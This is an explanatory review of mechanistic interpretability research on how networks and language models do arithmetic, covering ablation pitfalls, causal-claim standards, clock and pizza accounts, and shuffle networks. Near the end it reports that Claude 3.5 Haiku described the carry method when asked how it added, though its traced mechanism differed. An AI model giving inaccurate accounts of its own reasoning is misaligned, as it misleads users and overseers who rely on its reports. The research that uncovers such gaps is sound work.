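The opposite mistake is to reject a correct account because an intervention has no effect. Suppose two components both detect the carry in 27 + 15, and the tens column adds 1 if either of them signals it. Removing one signal leaves the answer at 42, so a researcher who ablates one component at a time will conclude that neither matters. Removing both changes the answer to 32. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) describes this as a general weakness of methods that remove a cause and look for a change in the output.

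Reversing the swap can reveal two components that each signal a carry. Neither signals one in 61 + 13. If one signal is enough, giving just one component its activation from 27 + 15 should change the answer from 74 to 84. If the tens column needs both signals, that swap would leave the answer at 74, but removing one signal from 27 + 15 would change the answer from 42 to 32. Researchers should therefore test each pair of inputs in both directions.

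Backup components, such as the heads that took over when Wang and colleagues ablated the name movers, respond to the ablation itself. To identify one, a researcher can record its activation before and after ablating the main component. A backup's activation changes, unlike that of a parallel detector. Ablating the backup together with the main component should then produce the missing effect. But GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three, so the researcher needs some idea of which heads to test together. A small or even positive effect on accuracy also doesn't prove that a head is irrelevant, because some heads make the correct answer less likely.

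Hu and colleagues describe a neuroscience experiment on mice that had to remember a planned movement during a delay. Activity on both sides of a motor area predicted the movement. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, the activity pattern quickly recovered, but when they silenced both, it did not recover before the delay ended. Either side could maintain the plan and help restore the other, so silencing only one would have made that side look unnecessary.

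### What each control can catch

Researchers can run the same search on an untrained network to measure how much of a score comes from the search. If trained and untrained networks both score 1.00, the score is no evidence for the rule, although the trained network may still follow it. Researchers can also randomize only the component they are studying. Makelov and colleagues replaced the weights of the layer-8 MLP with random numbers and found a direction with an even larger effect than the one they had found with the trained weights. The original direction's success was therefore poor evidence that training had given that MLP a position signal.

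Testing on new inputs catches maps that have memorized their examples, but only if the new inputs leave out the details a map could have memorized. Sutter and colleagues got perfect scores on prompts they hadn't used to train the maps, but the IIA was low when the test prompts also contained none of the names used in training. For a carry, the equivalent test would be to fit the map on sums with some pairs of last digits and test it on sums with other pairs, such as 8 and 7.

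Testing on new inputs shows whether an effect is repeatable, but a repeatable effect can still depend on a pathway that the network doesn't normally use and that the swap switches on. Makelov and colleagues always tested their directions on new names, objects, places and sentence templates, and the illusory one still removed 46.7% of the lead.

Researchers can also check that an intervention leaves unrelated abilities intact. For example, changing the carry should not stop the model from identifying the larger of two numbers. If it does, the intervention has probably damaged the network more broadly. Researchers can also check that related answers do change. If they edit a model to give Rome as the Eiffel Tower's city, it should also give Italy as the country. Makelov and colleagues cite earlier studies in which edits often failed to carry over to related facts. They also show that an edit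 can work by activating a dormant pathway in a layer that doesn't store the fact, so a successful edit doesn't establish where the fact was stored.

An ablation that harms addition but not comparison is still ambiguous evidence, because addition may be harder and therefore more sensitive to any damage. Neuroscientists address this problem by looking for a double dissociation, in which one kind of damage impairs the first ability but spares the second, and another kind does the reverse. A difference in difficulty can't explain both results. In a network, a researcher would need one component whose ablation harms addition but not comparison, and another whose ablation harms comparison but not addition.

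The circuits that Rai and colleagues found for addition and entity binding come close to a double dissociation, since each worked on its own task and failed on the other. But those results don't show which abilities the model would lose without each circuit, because the circuits were tested alone. Researchers also can't tell from a double dissociation what either component computes.

### Stating what the evidence identifies

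None of these controls covers every error, and two proposals from 2026 would require researchers to say which errors they have ruled out. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) borrow terms from causal inference, the study of how data can support claims about cause and effect. They propose that researchers state the quantity they are estimating, the interventions they have in mind, and their equivalence class, which is the set of hypotheses that their evidence cannot tell apart.

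In the three-digit adder, x + y, y + z and x + z form such a class if the only test is the swap from (4, 5, 6) into (1, 2, 3). Joshi and colleagues compare such cases to a magnetized and an unmagnetized iron filing, which look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet.

There are three levels of causal claim. For a model that refuses harmful requests, a researcher may find that an activation predicts refusal, that changing it makes refusal more likely on the tested prompts, or that a particular change would have produced refusal on a prompt where the model complied. Evidence at one level does not establish a claim at the next.

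Joshi and colleagues consider claims at the third level largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic for any single intervention a researcher can specify, because she can rerun the same network on the same prompt, which a doctor can't do with a patient. Claims about interventions and prompts that nobody has tried are harder to verify.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, propose that researchers state in the abstract whether they are making a causal claim and, if so, what strategy supports it. Researchers should also list their assumptions in a numbered section, test each core assumption or say what would count against it, and explain how their conclusions would change if that assumption were false. For activation patching, the assumptions include that the swapped-in activations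 don't trigger a dormant pathway and that the chosen components cover every pathway to the behaviour.

To show that such a standard is needed, Lin and Liu examined ten papers. None had a section on identifying assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Five treated a measure such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without separately stating what the claim assumed, and three did so in part. The other two were critiques of research methods. They chose the papers deliberately, and only one person classified them, so the counts don't measure how common the problem is.

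A second audit covered 30 papers and again found no dedicated sections, but the two people who classified them saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they couldn't have known what sections the papers contained. They also disagreed often about whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, with a kappa of 0.26, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Lin and Liu argue that this disagreement strengthens their case because it shows how unclear the papers are. But the disagreement could equally reflect unclear criteria or the lack of full texts.

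Their main example, the subspace illusion, is also weaker than they suggest. They say Wang and colleagues' study of the indirect-object circuit was vulnerable to it, but that study patched the outputs of whole heads, not learned directions. Makelov and colleagues also relied on that study's finding about the layer-8 MLP to recognise the illusion.

The case for disclosure doesn't depend on the audits. A researcher studying how a network carries when it adds two three-digit numbers could state that she is estimating how often, after a swap, the network gives the answer that column addition predicts. Each swap replaces the value of one direction in an MLP's activations with its value from another sum. She assumes that the swaps don't activate an unused pathway, and she tests this by also swapping the whole MLP activation. If swapping the whole activation doesn't change the carry, she can still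 claim that the direction can change the answer, but she can no longer use the swaps as evidence that the network normally uses it to carry.

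## Which rule did small, fully analysed networks turn out to use?

Some tasks have so few possible inputs that researchers can run a network on all of them and know exactly how often its answers fit the rule. Any remaining dispute is about how the network computes those answers. Researchers have studied networks that were almost always right on two such tasks, adding numbers on a circle and combining shuffles, and for each task they came to different conclusions about the mechanism.

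### Addition as rotation

In addition modulo 12, the numbers run from 0 to 11 and then start again, as on a clock face, so 10 + 5 = 3. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. The network soon answered all the training sums correctly while failing on the others, as a lookup table would. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other sums rose to nearly 100%, a late jump that researchers call grokking.

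Nanda and colleagues concluded that the trained network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles with two trigonometric identities:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$
$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

Here w is the angle that represents 1. On a clock face, w is 30°, so 10 and 5 become 300° and 150°. The identities give the sum of these angles a cosine of 0 and a sine of 1, which puts it at 90°, or 3 o'clock. The network then gives each candidate answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the correct sum.

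It does this with five different angles at once and adds the results:

$$\mathrm{Score}(c) = \sum_{k} \alpha_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right), \qquad k \in \{14, 35, 41, 42, 52\}$$

The α's are weights, and each k is a frequency, the number of times the numbers 0 to 112 wind around the circle. A single frequency would pick the right answer by only a tiny margin. With k = 14, for example, the correct answer scores 1 and an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998. With all five frequencies weighted equally, those scores become 5 and 1.40.

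Nanda and colleagues gave four lines of evidence:

- The weights that convert each number into activations have sizeable components at only 6 of 56 possible frequencies, and later parts of the network use five of those.
- The weights that convert the MLP's activations into scores lie almost entirely along ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. The activations along these directions closely follow cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)), which explain 93% to 98% of their variation.
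- For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula with a single frequency explains more than 85% of the variation in activation.
- Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores greatly increased the loss, while removing everything else reduced it by 70%.

The first three are observations, and the fourth is an intervention that shows which frequencies matter. None of them compares the trigonometric explanation with a competing one that uses the same frequencies.

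The researchers also followed the circuit through training by measuring how well the network did with only the five frequencies, and how well it did on the training sums without them. The circuit formed between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, before accuracy on new sums jumped. The jump came when training removed the memorised answers. Just before the jump, the network would have appeared from its answers alone to have only memorised the training sums, although it already had the circuit for the general rule.

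### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found a rival method that uses the same frequencies. They trained two networks to add modulo 59, a standard transformer and one whose attention they fixed to give every token the same weight. Both networks placed the numbers on circles, but Zhong and colleagues argue that only the standard one adds angles in the way Nanda and colleagues described. They call that method the clock and the other network's method the pizza.

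The pizza method averages the two points on the circle. For 10 and 5 on a clock face, the midpoint is at (−0.18, −0.18). Every pair of numbers that adds up to 3 on the clock has its midpoint on the same straight line through the centre, so the network can find the answer by identifying the midpoint's line. The areas closest to each line look like pizza slices.

Two sums with the same answer can have midpoints on opposite sides of the centre, as 1 + 2 and 10 + 5 do. The network can treat both sides alike by using absolute values, since |cos t| − |sin t| is approximately cos 2t. Absolute values are easy for these networks to compute because their neurons apply ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The clock method instead has to multiply one number's sines and cosines by the other's, which Zhong and colleagues say a transformer can do with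 attention.

For a single circle, the two methods give these scores:

$$Q_{\text{clock}} = \cos(w(a+b-c)), \qquad Q_{\text{pizza}} = \left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The extra factor in the pizza score is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which is zero when the two numbers are opposite each other. On a clock face, the midpoints for 10 + 4 and 9 + 3 are both at the centre, although the answers are 2 and 0. With 59 numbers on the circle, no two are exactly opposite, but some nearly are. Using several circles helps because numbers that are nearly opposite on one may not be on another.

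The factor is the same for every candidate answer, so unless it is zero, both methods choose the same one. Even a complete list of the network's answers couldn't distinguish them, but its scores can. Zhong and colleagues measured how far the score of the correct answer depends on the difference between the two numbers:

$$q = \frac{\frac{1}{p}\sum_{d}\mathrm{std}_a\,(L_{a,\,a+d})}{\mathrm{std}_{a,b}\,(L_{a,b})}$$

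L<sub>a,b</sub> is the score of the correct answer to a + b, p is 59, and std is the standard deviation. The value of q is 0 if the difference d determines the score, as in the pizza formula, and close to 1 if the difference does not affect it.

They also measured how the scores respond to small changes in the activations for a and for b. These responses, or gradients, should be identical in the pizza method, because it uses only the average of the two activations, but they generally differ in the clock method.

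| Measurement | Clock predicts | Pizza predicts | Standard network | Network with fixed attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the two gradients | below 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.99 |
| q | near 1 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| Accuracy with only three circles | no failures tied to a − b | failures at some values of a − b | 100% | 91.4% |

With only one circle, the fixed-attention network's accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it always failed when the numbers differed by certain amounts, as the pizza account predicts. For single circles, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the network's scores and the clock formula explained 75%. The clock formula explained that much, despite describing the wrong method, because the two formulas share most of their structure.

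The clock account doesn't fully explain the standard network. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one of the network's circles, the correct answer's score varied with a + b, which the clock formula doesn't predict. They suspect that the final step, which turns angles into scores, is imprecise.

Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks with intermediate amounts of attention and found a sharp change from pizza to clock as attention increased. Wider networks needed more attention before they switched. But only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers, met the researchers' strict criterion for arranging the numbers in circles. Others arranged them along lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers left analysing those networks to future work.

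### When are two methods the same?

McCracken and colleagues argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) that these apparently different solutions are forms of one abstract algorithm. The two formulas make this plausible, since both methods place the numbers on circles, score answers by cos(w(a + b − c)) and combine several circles. Both can fairly be described as adding by rotation, but the more detailed description, that the network multiplies sines and cosines, fits only the clock. The detailed description also lets researchers make predictions that the general one doesn't, such as which sums will fail when only one circle is left.

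In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose a way to compare two networks' methods without first working out what either method is. They make variants of each network by changing parts that its method doesn't use. If the two networks share a method, one network's internal activations should be at least as similar to the other network's as to those of its own variants.

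The researchers tested the comparison on networks that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six programs for the task, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks from each. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate. On a scale where 1 means the comparison detects no difference between two networks, pairs from the same program scored high, pairs from different sorting programs averaged 0.43, and pairs of one sorting and one counting network averaged 0.01. This suggests that methods can be partly similar. However, all the networks came from hand-written programs, so the comparison might work less well on trained networks, where researchers first have to find out which parts of the network its method doesn't use.

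Researchers can also miss a simple method because they describe the activations in the wrong terms. Networks that multiply modulo a prime number seem to need nearly every frequency when researchers analyse them as they would networks that add. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a workshop paper, reports that only a few frequencies remain if researchers first reorder the numbers. Modulo 7, for example, the successive powers of 3, starting from 3⁰, are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Listing the numbers by their exponents turns multiplication into addition, and according to the paper, the network adds the exponents on a circle.

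### Two accounts of combining shuffles

The second dispute is about networks that combine shuffles of five objects, such as cards. There are 120 shuffles and 14,400 ordered pairs of them. The network receives two shuffles and must output the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one after the other. Unlike in addition, the order matters. The shuffles form a group, a set of operations that can be combined and undone, and combining them is called group multiplication.

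Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network represents each shuffle as a matrix, a square table of numbers, and multiplies the matrices. Mathematicians can choose the matrices so that multiplying them corresponds to combining the shuffles. If ρ(a) is the matrix for shuffle a, the score of a candidate answer c is

$$\mathrm{Score}(c) = \mathrm{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c)^{-1}\big)$$

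where tr, the trace, is the sum of the numbers on the diagonal. Suppose each matrix is a five-by-five table of zeros and ones that records where each card goes. The trace then counts the cards that c puts in the same place as the correct answer does. It is 5 when c is correct and at most 3 otherwise. The network that Chughtai and colleagues studied in most detail used a four-by-four version, whose trace is always one lower, and a single number that records whether a shuffle is equivalent to an even or an odd number of swaps. The trigonometric method for modular addition is a special case in which the matrices are rotations.

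Traces from these two versions explained 84.8% of the variation in the network's scores, and the researchers could recover the matrix for the combined shuffle almost exactly from the activations. Removing the four-by-four product from the activations raised the loss from 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing, while removing the separate traces of a and b made no difference. But the product accounted for only 11% of the variation in the neurons concerned, so a different description of them might explain more.

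Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained 128 networks of the same design on the same task and reached a different conclusion. They found that each shuffle's contribution to a neuron's activation took only a few distinct values. In their account, many neurons detect whether a particular card ends up in a particular place.

Suppose a neuron detects whether card 1 ends up in place 5. The first shuffle moves card 1 to an intermediate place, and the second moves a card from an intermediate place to place 5. If these intermediate places are the same, card 1 ends up in place 5. The neuron can test this by giving the five places the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 and subtracting the value of one intermediate place from that of the other. The result is zero only if the places match. The 25 combinations of card and place are enough to identify any shuffle.

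The set of all shuffles that put card 1 in place 5 is a coset, which gives the account its name. There are 25 such sets, one for each combination of card and place, and each shuffle belongs to five of them. The number of sets that two shuffles share is the number of cards they put in the same place. This is also the trace of the five-by-five matrices, so the scores fit both accounts.

Stander and colleagues then changed parts of the networks and compared the results with their predictions.

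| Observation or intervention | Matrix account | Coset account | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores follow the traces | predicts this | predicts this | they do |
| Reverse the sign of one shuffle's activations | accuracy collapses | accuracy collapses | 0% |
| Reverse both signs | no effect | no effect | 100% |
| Each shuffle contributes only a few distinct values to a neuron | no prediction | predicts this | true of most neurons |
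| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | no prediction | loss falls | loss falls from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³ |

The results with reversed signs don't distinguish the accounts, because reversing one matrix reverses the product, which gives the correct answer the lowest score, and reversing both leaves the product unchanged. The absolute-value test is more informative, because a neuron with ReLU misses a mismatch whenever the difference is negative, and taking the absolute value restores it. Another test supports the idea that zero indicates a match. Noise that tended to push activations above zero lowered accuracy to 88%, while noise that tended to push them below zero, where ReLU removes it, lowered it only to 98%.

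The absolute-value result leaves the matrix account incomplete but doesn't contradict it, because the account doesn't include the details of how the neurons multiply. Stander and colleagues challenge the account more directly, because they found no evidence in their networks that the first layer stores matrices or that the neurons multiply them, apart from the single number for even and odd shuffles.

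### An account that combines the two

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that fits both accounts. In their description, the network has a small set of arrows, and the matrix for each shuffle rearranges these arrows among themselves. The four-by-four matrices have five arrows, evenly spaced in four dimensions. Each neuron measures the arrows along a single direction, giving five numbers, such as the 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 in the coset example. So Chughtai and colleagues had identified the right matrices, and Stander and colleagues had correctly noticed that the neurons take only a few values.

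The final layer makes each neuron lower the score of answers that put its card in its place and slightly raise the scores of all other answers. With the five values above and suitable scaling, the formula that Wu and colleagues give simplifies to

$$\mathrm{Score}(c) = 10 - \tfrac{5}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\max\big(0,\; v(q_i) - v(p_i)\big)$$

Here the first shuffle moves card i to place p<sub>i</sub>, and the second shuffle would have to take it from place q<sub>i</sub> for c to be correct. The function v gives the value of each place. For the correct answer, p<sub>i</sub> and q<sub>i</sub> are the same for every card, so the score is 10. For a wrong answer, the q's are the same five places in a different order, so v(q<sub>i</sub>) is higher than v(p<sub>i</sub>) for at least one card, which lowers the score. For example, if c confuses two cards in places with the values 4 and 2, its score is 7.5.

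This formula also explains why the absolute value helped so much. The increases and decreases in value always cancel out, so counting both doubles the gap between the correct answer and every wrong one. When errors are very rare, doubling the gaps roughly squares the loss. Squaring 2 × 10⁻⁶ gives 4 × 10⁻¹², and the measured loss was even lower.

Networks that use the same method can still differ in the details. Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 networks, each from a different random starting point, on shuffles of five objects. The networks differed in how many matrix types they learned and which ones, and none learned the six-dimensional type. Researchers can therefore use an analysis of one network to choose which components to look for in another, but not to determine which ones it uses.

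### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

Wu and colleagues tested their account by using it to prove that networks are accurate. Gross and colleagues had introduced this method, known as compact proofs, in 2024 with networks that find the largest of four numbers. The researcher writes a program, called a verifier, that takes the network's weights and a proposed explanation and returns a guaranteed minimum accuracy over all inputs:

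$$V(\theta, \pi) \le \mathrm{accuracy}(\theta)$$

θ stands for the weights and π for the explanation. The inequality must hold even if the explanation is wrong. A verifier that always returns 0 meets this requirement but is useless. One that runs the network on every input returns the exact accuracy without needing an explanation, but takes the longest. A good explanation should allow a faster verifier to return a number close to the true accuracy.

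For the shuffling networks, the verifier uses the explanation to build an idealised version of the network and works out how far the correct answer is ahead of the best wrong answer in it. It then calculates the most that the differences between the real and idealised networks could reduce this lead. If the lead is larger than that, the real network must give the correct answer.

The explanation saves time because of a symmetry in the idealised network, where an answer's score depends only on how it differs from the correct answer. The correct answer therefore has the same lead for all 14,400 pairs of shuffles, and the verifier needs to calculate it only once. The verifier still has to bound the differences between the idealised network and the real one, which takes most of the skill.

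For the shuffles of five objects, the verifier ran three times faster than testing every pair, and it guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks. On such a small task, the guarantee is more useful for testing the explanation than for establishing accuracy, since all 14,400 pairs are easy to check directly. A false account of the weights would usually leave large differences between the real and idealised networks, which would weaken the guarantee.

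The weak guarantees for the other 55% of the networks are harder to interpret. The explanation might have been wrong or incomplete, or the verifier might have overestimated the effect of small irregularities. Wu and colleagues couldn't obtain any useful guarantee from the earlier matrix and coset accounts alone. This favours their more complete account, but it doesn't rule out that another verifier could do better with the earlier ones.

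### Checking each step of an explanation

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, propose four conditions, which they call axioms, for an explanation that consists of a series of steps. The first two compare the network's internal states with those the explanation predicts. The other two replace part of the network with the explanation and check whether the network's output changes. In each pair, one condition tests a single step, and the other tests all the steps up to a given point because small errors can accumulate. Researchers estimate each condition's error rate on a sample of inputs.

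They applied the conditions to a small transformer that solves logic puzzles called 2-SAT. Each puzzle has ten clauses, such as "x is true or y is false", and at most five variables, so there are up to 32 ways to make the variables true or false. The network has to decide whether any of these satisfies every clause. It answered 99.76% of new puzzles correctly.

Palumbo and colleagues concluded that the network's first layer identifies the clauses and its second layer tests the possible choices. In the second layer, 34 neurons respond to puzzles that particular choices would satisfy, and the network classifies a puzzle as satisfiable if any of these neurons is sufficiently active. This is a general rule for five variables, but the number of choices doubles with every extra variable, and much more efficient procedures for 2-SAT exist.

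The researchers wrote two descriptions of these neurons. In the simple one, each neuron responds if any choice on its list satisfies the puzzle. In the more detailed one, some choices can also make a neuron less active. The table shows 95% confidence upper limits on the error rates.

| Test of the explanation up to the 34 neurons | Simple description | Detailed description |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted neuron states don't match the network's | 30.9% | 18.2% |
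| Replacing the states changes the network's answer | 0.3% | 1.3% |

The simple description was worse at predicting the neurons but better at preserving the answers. A researcher who tested only the answers would have chosen the less accurate account of the network's internal states. The replacement results also depended on a generous setting. When a neuron was active according to the description, Palumbo and colleagues set its activation to 2, well above the 0.5 threshold they used to classify neurons as active. Without this boost, the replacement changed up to 13.5% of the answers with the simple description and 24.9% with the detailed one.

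They also used the four conditions to check the trigonometric account of modular addition. It passed with no mismatches, which put the error rate below 0.034%. For the middle step, they counted two states as equal if both had the same effect on the rest of the computation. When they instead compared values rounded to one decimal place, the predicted and actual states never matched. The clock account might also pass the looser comparison for a pizza network, because the pizza's extra factor changes the size of the scores but not which answer scores highest.

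## Do language models apply one rule or many partial ones?

Language models learn to add as a by-product of learning to continue text, so their mechanisms may be less tidy than the rotations that small networks trained only on addition use. Researchers have reported both a collection of partial rules and a single trigonometric procedure, sometimes for the same model.

### Sorting neurons into heuristics

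The addition circuit that Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama3-8B contains six attention heads and all the MLPs. The most important heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the position of the equals sign. To find where the answer first appears, the researchers trained probes to read it from the activations after each layer. The probes worked well only at the last position, from layer 16 onwards, so the researchers focused on the MLPs in the second half of the model.

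The researchers patched the neurons in those MLPs one at a time and ranked them by their effect on the answer. The model could answer correctly with only the top 200 neurons in each layer, about 1.5% of the total, when the researchers replaced the activations of the others with averages. This left 3,200 neurons for each arithmetic operation. Many had recognisable patterns of activity. Some responded when a number in the problem or the answer fell in a certain range. Others responded to numbers with a certain remainder after division (such as even numbers), to a pattern of digits, or to two equal numbers.

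A program then assigned the labels. For a category such as "the answer is between 150 and 180", it listed every sum in the category, and an equal number of sums on which the neuron did most to raise the correct answer's score. If the two lists overlapped by at least 60%, the neuron got the label. For neurons that respond to only one of the numbers, the program used their activity alone. It labelled 91% of the neurons, but the threshold is lenient for broad categories. Half of all sums have an even first number, so a neuron unrelated to evenness would already overlap with that category by about 50%.

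To test the labels, Nikankin and colleagues ablated all the neurons with a given label and measured accuracy on sums that the model had answered correctly. For addition, average accuracy fell to 56% on sums that matched the label and 86% on sums that didn't. They also ablated neurons whose labels matched a particular prompt. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 of these per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero, while removing randomly chosen heuristic neurons reduced it much less.

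These results are evidence against a mechanism in which every neuron contributes equally to every sum. They are weaker evidence for the labels, because the program chose many of them based on which sums each neuron helped most, so removing a neuron should make the model worse at those sums. The circuit's high faithfulness is not evidence for the labels.

To see why the model sometimes fails, the researchers also compared prompts it answered wrongly with prompts it answered correctly. The wrongly answered prompts had more matching neurons on average, so the errors did not come from a shortage of heuristics. But the total support those neurons gave the correct answer was slightly lower than on the correctly answered prompts. The comparison used only 50 prompts of each kind.

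### Predicting which problems will fail

A label is more convincing if it predicts the effect of an ablation on new problems. *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation* (Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich, 2026) tests labels this way with a method called MechaRule. In GPT-J and two versions of Qwen2, it ablates single coordinates of the MLPs' output (the numbers an MLP adds to the residual stream) rather than the neurons inside the MLPs.

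For each coordinate, the researchers recorded which answers changed from right to wrong or wrong to right. A program then searched for a rule that predicted these changes from conditions such as "the first number is divisible by 3" or "the result is between 175 and 200". They scored each rule on held-out problems, using a correlation that is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions, and counted a rule as good if it scored at least 0.70.

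Testing every coordinate separately would have taken too long, so the researchers ablated groups of coordinates, discarded the groups with little effect, and kept halving the rest until single coordinates remained. Where they could compare this search with exhaustive testing, it had found 129 of the 133 coordinates with the largest effects, but only 66% of all coordinates whose ablation changed at least a fifth of the answers. They made these comparisons on arithmetic and on a second task, in which they tried to get harmful answers from the models.

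| Model | Correct arithmetic answers before ablation | Influential coordinates found | Coordinates with a good rule on new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 71.8% | 135 | 114 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 55.2% | 40 | 12 |
| GPT-J | 2.0% | 310 | 115 |

The effect of ablating a coordinate is often predictable from simple properties of the problem, but this doesn't make each coordinate a partial rule for arithmetic. Ablating one coordinate in layer 4 of Qwen2-7B left at most 3% of previously correct answers intact, which suggests that it damaged something nearly all the problems depend on. In each model, every correct answer could be spoiled by at least one of the ablations, but a few coordinates like the one in Qwen2-7B could account for most of those failures. For GPT-J, this result covers only 2% of the problems, because the model got the rest wrong.

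Sovrano and colleagues also ran a control in which they guided the search with deliberately false rules. Across both tasks, the search with real rules found 399 coordinates whose rules worked well on new problems, compared with 124 for the control. But the search with real rules also found about six times as many coordinates for which the program could write any rule, and 27% of those had good rules, compared with 51% for the control. Real rules helped the researchers find more coordinates, but the control doesn't show that they led to better descriptions. Sovrano and colleagues say their ablations are evidence that a coordinate is necessary, but not that it is sufficient or that its rule is the only possible description.

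### Numbers on a helix

The single-procedure account comes from Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and began with how the models store each number. In GPT-J, the activations for successive numbers contained patterns that repeated every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers, plus a part that grew steadily with the number. They combined these in one formula:

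$$h_a = C\,B(a)^{\mathsf T}, \qquad B(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\ \text{ for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100\right]$$

Here h<sub>a</sub> is the activation for the number a, and C is a table of fitted weights. B(a) contains nine values, one for the steady part and two for the number's position on each of four circles. A point that moves around a circle while moving steadily forward traces a helix, so the researchers call the pattern a generalised helix.

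To add 27 and 15, a model could add their angles on each circle. On the circle with period 10, each step is 36°, so 27 is at 252° and 15 is at 180°. The total is 432°, or 72° after a full turn, which is the position of numbers ending in 2. On the circle with period 100, the angles are 97.2° and 54°, which add up to 151.2°, the position of 42. All four circles repeat every 100 numbers, so 42 and 142 have the same position on each circle, but their steady parts differ.

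To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran it on a sum with a different first number, then replaced that number's activation with the value the helix formula gives for the original number. They measured how much this raised the original answer's raw score, and compared the increase with those produced by the original number's actual activation and by other nine-part summaries of it. The table shows the effect at the best layer.

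| Replacement for the activation of a | a + b | a − 23 | a × 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual activation | 8.34 | 7.45 | 7.86 |
| Helix | 7.21 | 7.05 | 5.16 |
| Circles without the steady part | 6.83 | 6.52 | 4.85 |
| Nine directions in which activations vary most | 6.13 | 6.16 | 6.65 |
| Polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 | 2.93 | 4.84 |

For addition, the helix kept 86% of the actual activation's effect and did better than the other summaries. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no effect, so the formula isn't so flexible that it can fit any data. Removing the helix directions did roughly as much damage as removing the whole activation. But for multiplication by 1.5, the helix did worse than the nine directions, so it probably leaves out something the model uses for that task.

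The researchers then found that activations at the last position closely fit a helix for a + b, and that inserting this helix in the right layers raised the correct answer's score. In GPT-J, a few attention heads move the helices for a and b to the last position, mostly in layers 9 to 14. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then produce the helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer.

They also tested whether their description could replace the neurons' real inputs, a kind of test that Nikankin and colleagues' labels lack. They selected 4,587 neurons, about 1% of the total, and fitted the input to each with waves that depended on a, b and a + b. When they replaced the real inputs in GPT-J with the fitted values and ablated the other neurons, the model performed about 75% as well as it did with the real inputs. This supports describing the neurons' inputs as waves, although each fit had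 27 adjustable numbers.

Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate how GPT-J gets from the helices for a and b to the helix for a + b. They suspect that it uses the same trigonometric identities as the clock method in small networks, and they treat the helix for a + b as compelling evidence for this. This overstates the evidence, because any mechanism that stored its result in the same format would produce that helix, including a lookup table. The helix for a + b also had less effect in Llama3.1-8B than in GPT-J, and they accept that the clock may be only one of several methods in use.

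### Two pathways in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model adds 36 and 59. They trained a second network to imitate the model's MLPs using millions of units called features, only a few of which are active at a time. Features are usually easier to interpret than neurons, but the imitation is imperfect, so the researchers checked their results by changing activations in the original model.

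"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes two parallel pathways that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add 36 and 59. One is approximate and gives an answer near 92. The other uses a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and promotes answers ending in 5. Of the numbers ending in 5, 95 is the closest to 92. This works without a carry as long as the approximate pathway is off by less than 5. When asked how it got the answer, however, the model described the standard school method of carrying the 1.

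Suppressing features in the approximate pathway did not affect the last-digit pathway. When the researchers suppressed the last-digit feature, the model's answers spread over a range of about five numbers. In column addition, the tens digit depends on the last digits, so this result fits the two-pathway account better.

A more decisive test would replace the feature for 6 + 9 with one for 1 + 2. Under column addition, the last digit would become 3 and the carry would disappear, giving 83. If the approximate pathway works independently, the model should output 93, the number ending in 3 closest to its estimate.

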